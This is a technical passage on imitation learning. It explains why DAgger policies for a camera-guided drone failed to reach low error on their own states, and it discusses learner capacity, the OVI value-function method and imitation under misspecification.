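The drone policies did not meet the guarantee's condition of a low error on the learner's own states. On states that the first DAgger policy had reached in the second round, its median error was 0.49 m/s, hardly better than the cloned policy's 0.50 m/s. On states from the third round, the second DAgger policy's error was 0.47 m/s. There are several possible reasons:

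- **Too few rounds.** The guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of a run, and a one-minute flight has about 1,800 decisions. Lee ran three rounds. But the error barely fell between them, so there is little sign that a few more would have been enough.
- **Errors that nobody can undo.** The supervisor prevented many collisions during training, but it was absent from the test flights.
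- **Cues that the learner can't see.** The expert knew the position of every tree, while the camera covered only 73 degrees. On the expert's own flights, its recommended direction lay outside the camera's view, or where the depth reading was invalid, in 3.7% of frames. On the first DAgger policy's flights, this happened in 34% of frames.

The third reason is the best supported, since the policy's mistakes took it to places where the expert's answers depended on things the policy couldn't see. It doesn't explain every collision, though. Lee traced 25 collisions of the first DAgger policy without the filter, and 13 were with trees in plain view.

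In Guo and colleagues' study, the operator's corrections covered the right situations, but the network was most likely too small to represent the whole action. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a related failure in language models that write programs to predict how a game will proceed. The model could not infer a rare rule from labelled states that its current program had reached, even though those examples showed the rule clearly.

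Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on four simulated control tasks in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* The experts were networks with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units and got worse as the learner shrank, so interaction alone did not make up for a learner too small to represent the expert.

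Their own algorithm, OVI, also queries the expert about states the learner reaches, but it learns a value function, which estimates how much reward would follow from each action if the expert then took over. The value function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. If the expert uses a complicated rule to choose between two equally fast routes, a policy has to learn that rule, while a value function only has to rate the routes equally. Without observing the rewards, OVI searches for the value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, then makes highly valued actions more likely. It performed well even with two units per layer.

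Viano and colleagues also prove that this advantage requires interaction. They construct tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method that learns from recordings alone needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states. Interaction can therefore do more than provide examples of recovery, but only if the algorithm uses the expert's answers for something easier than copying every action.

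A larger network would not have given the drone policy access to the expert's map. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies the general case, in which the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, and gives the example of a human driver who understands hand gestures at a crossing. Because the trees stand still, a memory of recent images could recover some of what has left the drone camera's view, as the 15-second memory does for Lee's filter. But those images would also reveal how the drone has just been moving, which would give the policy another way to copy previous actions.
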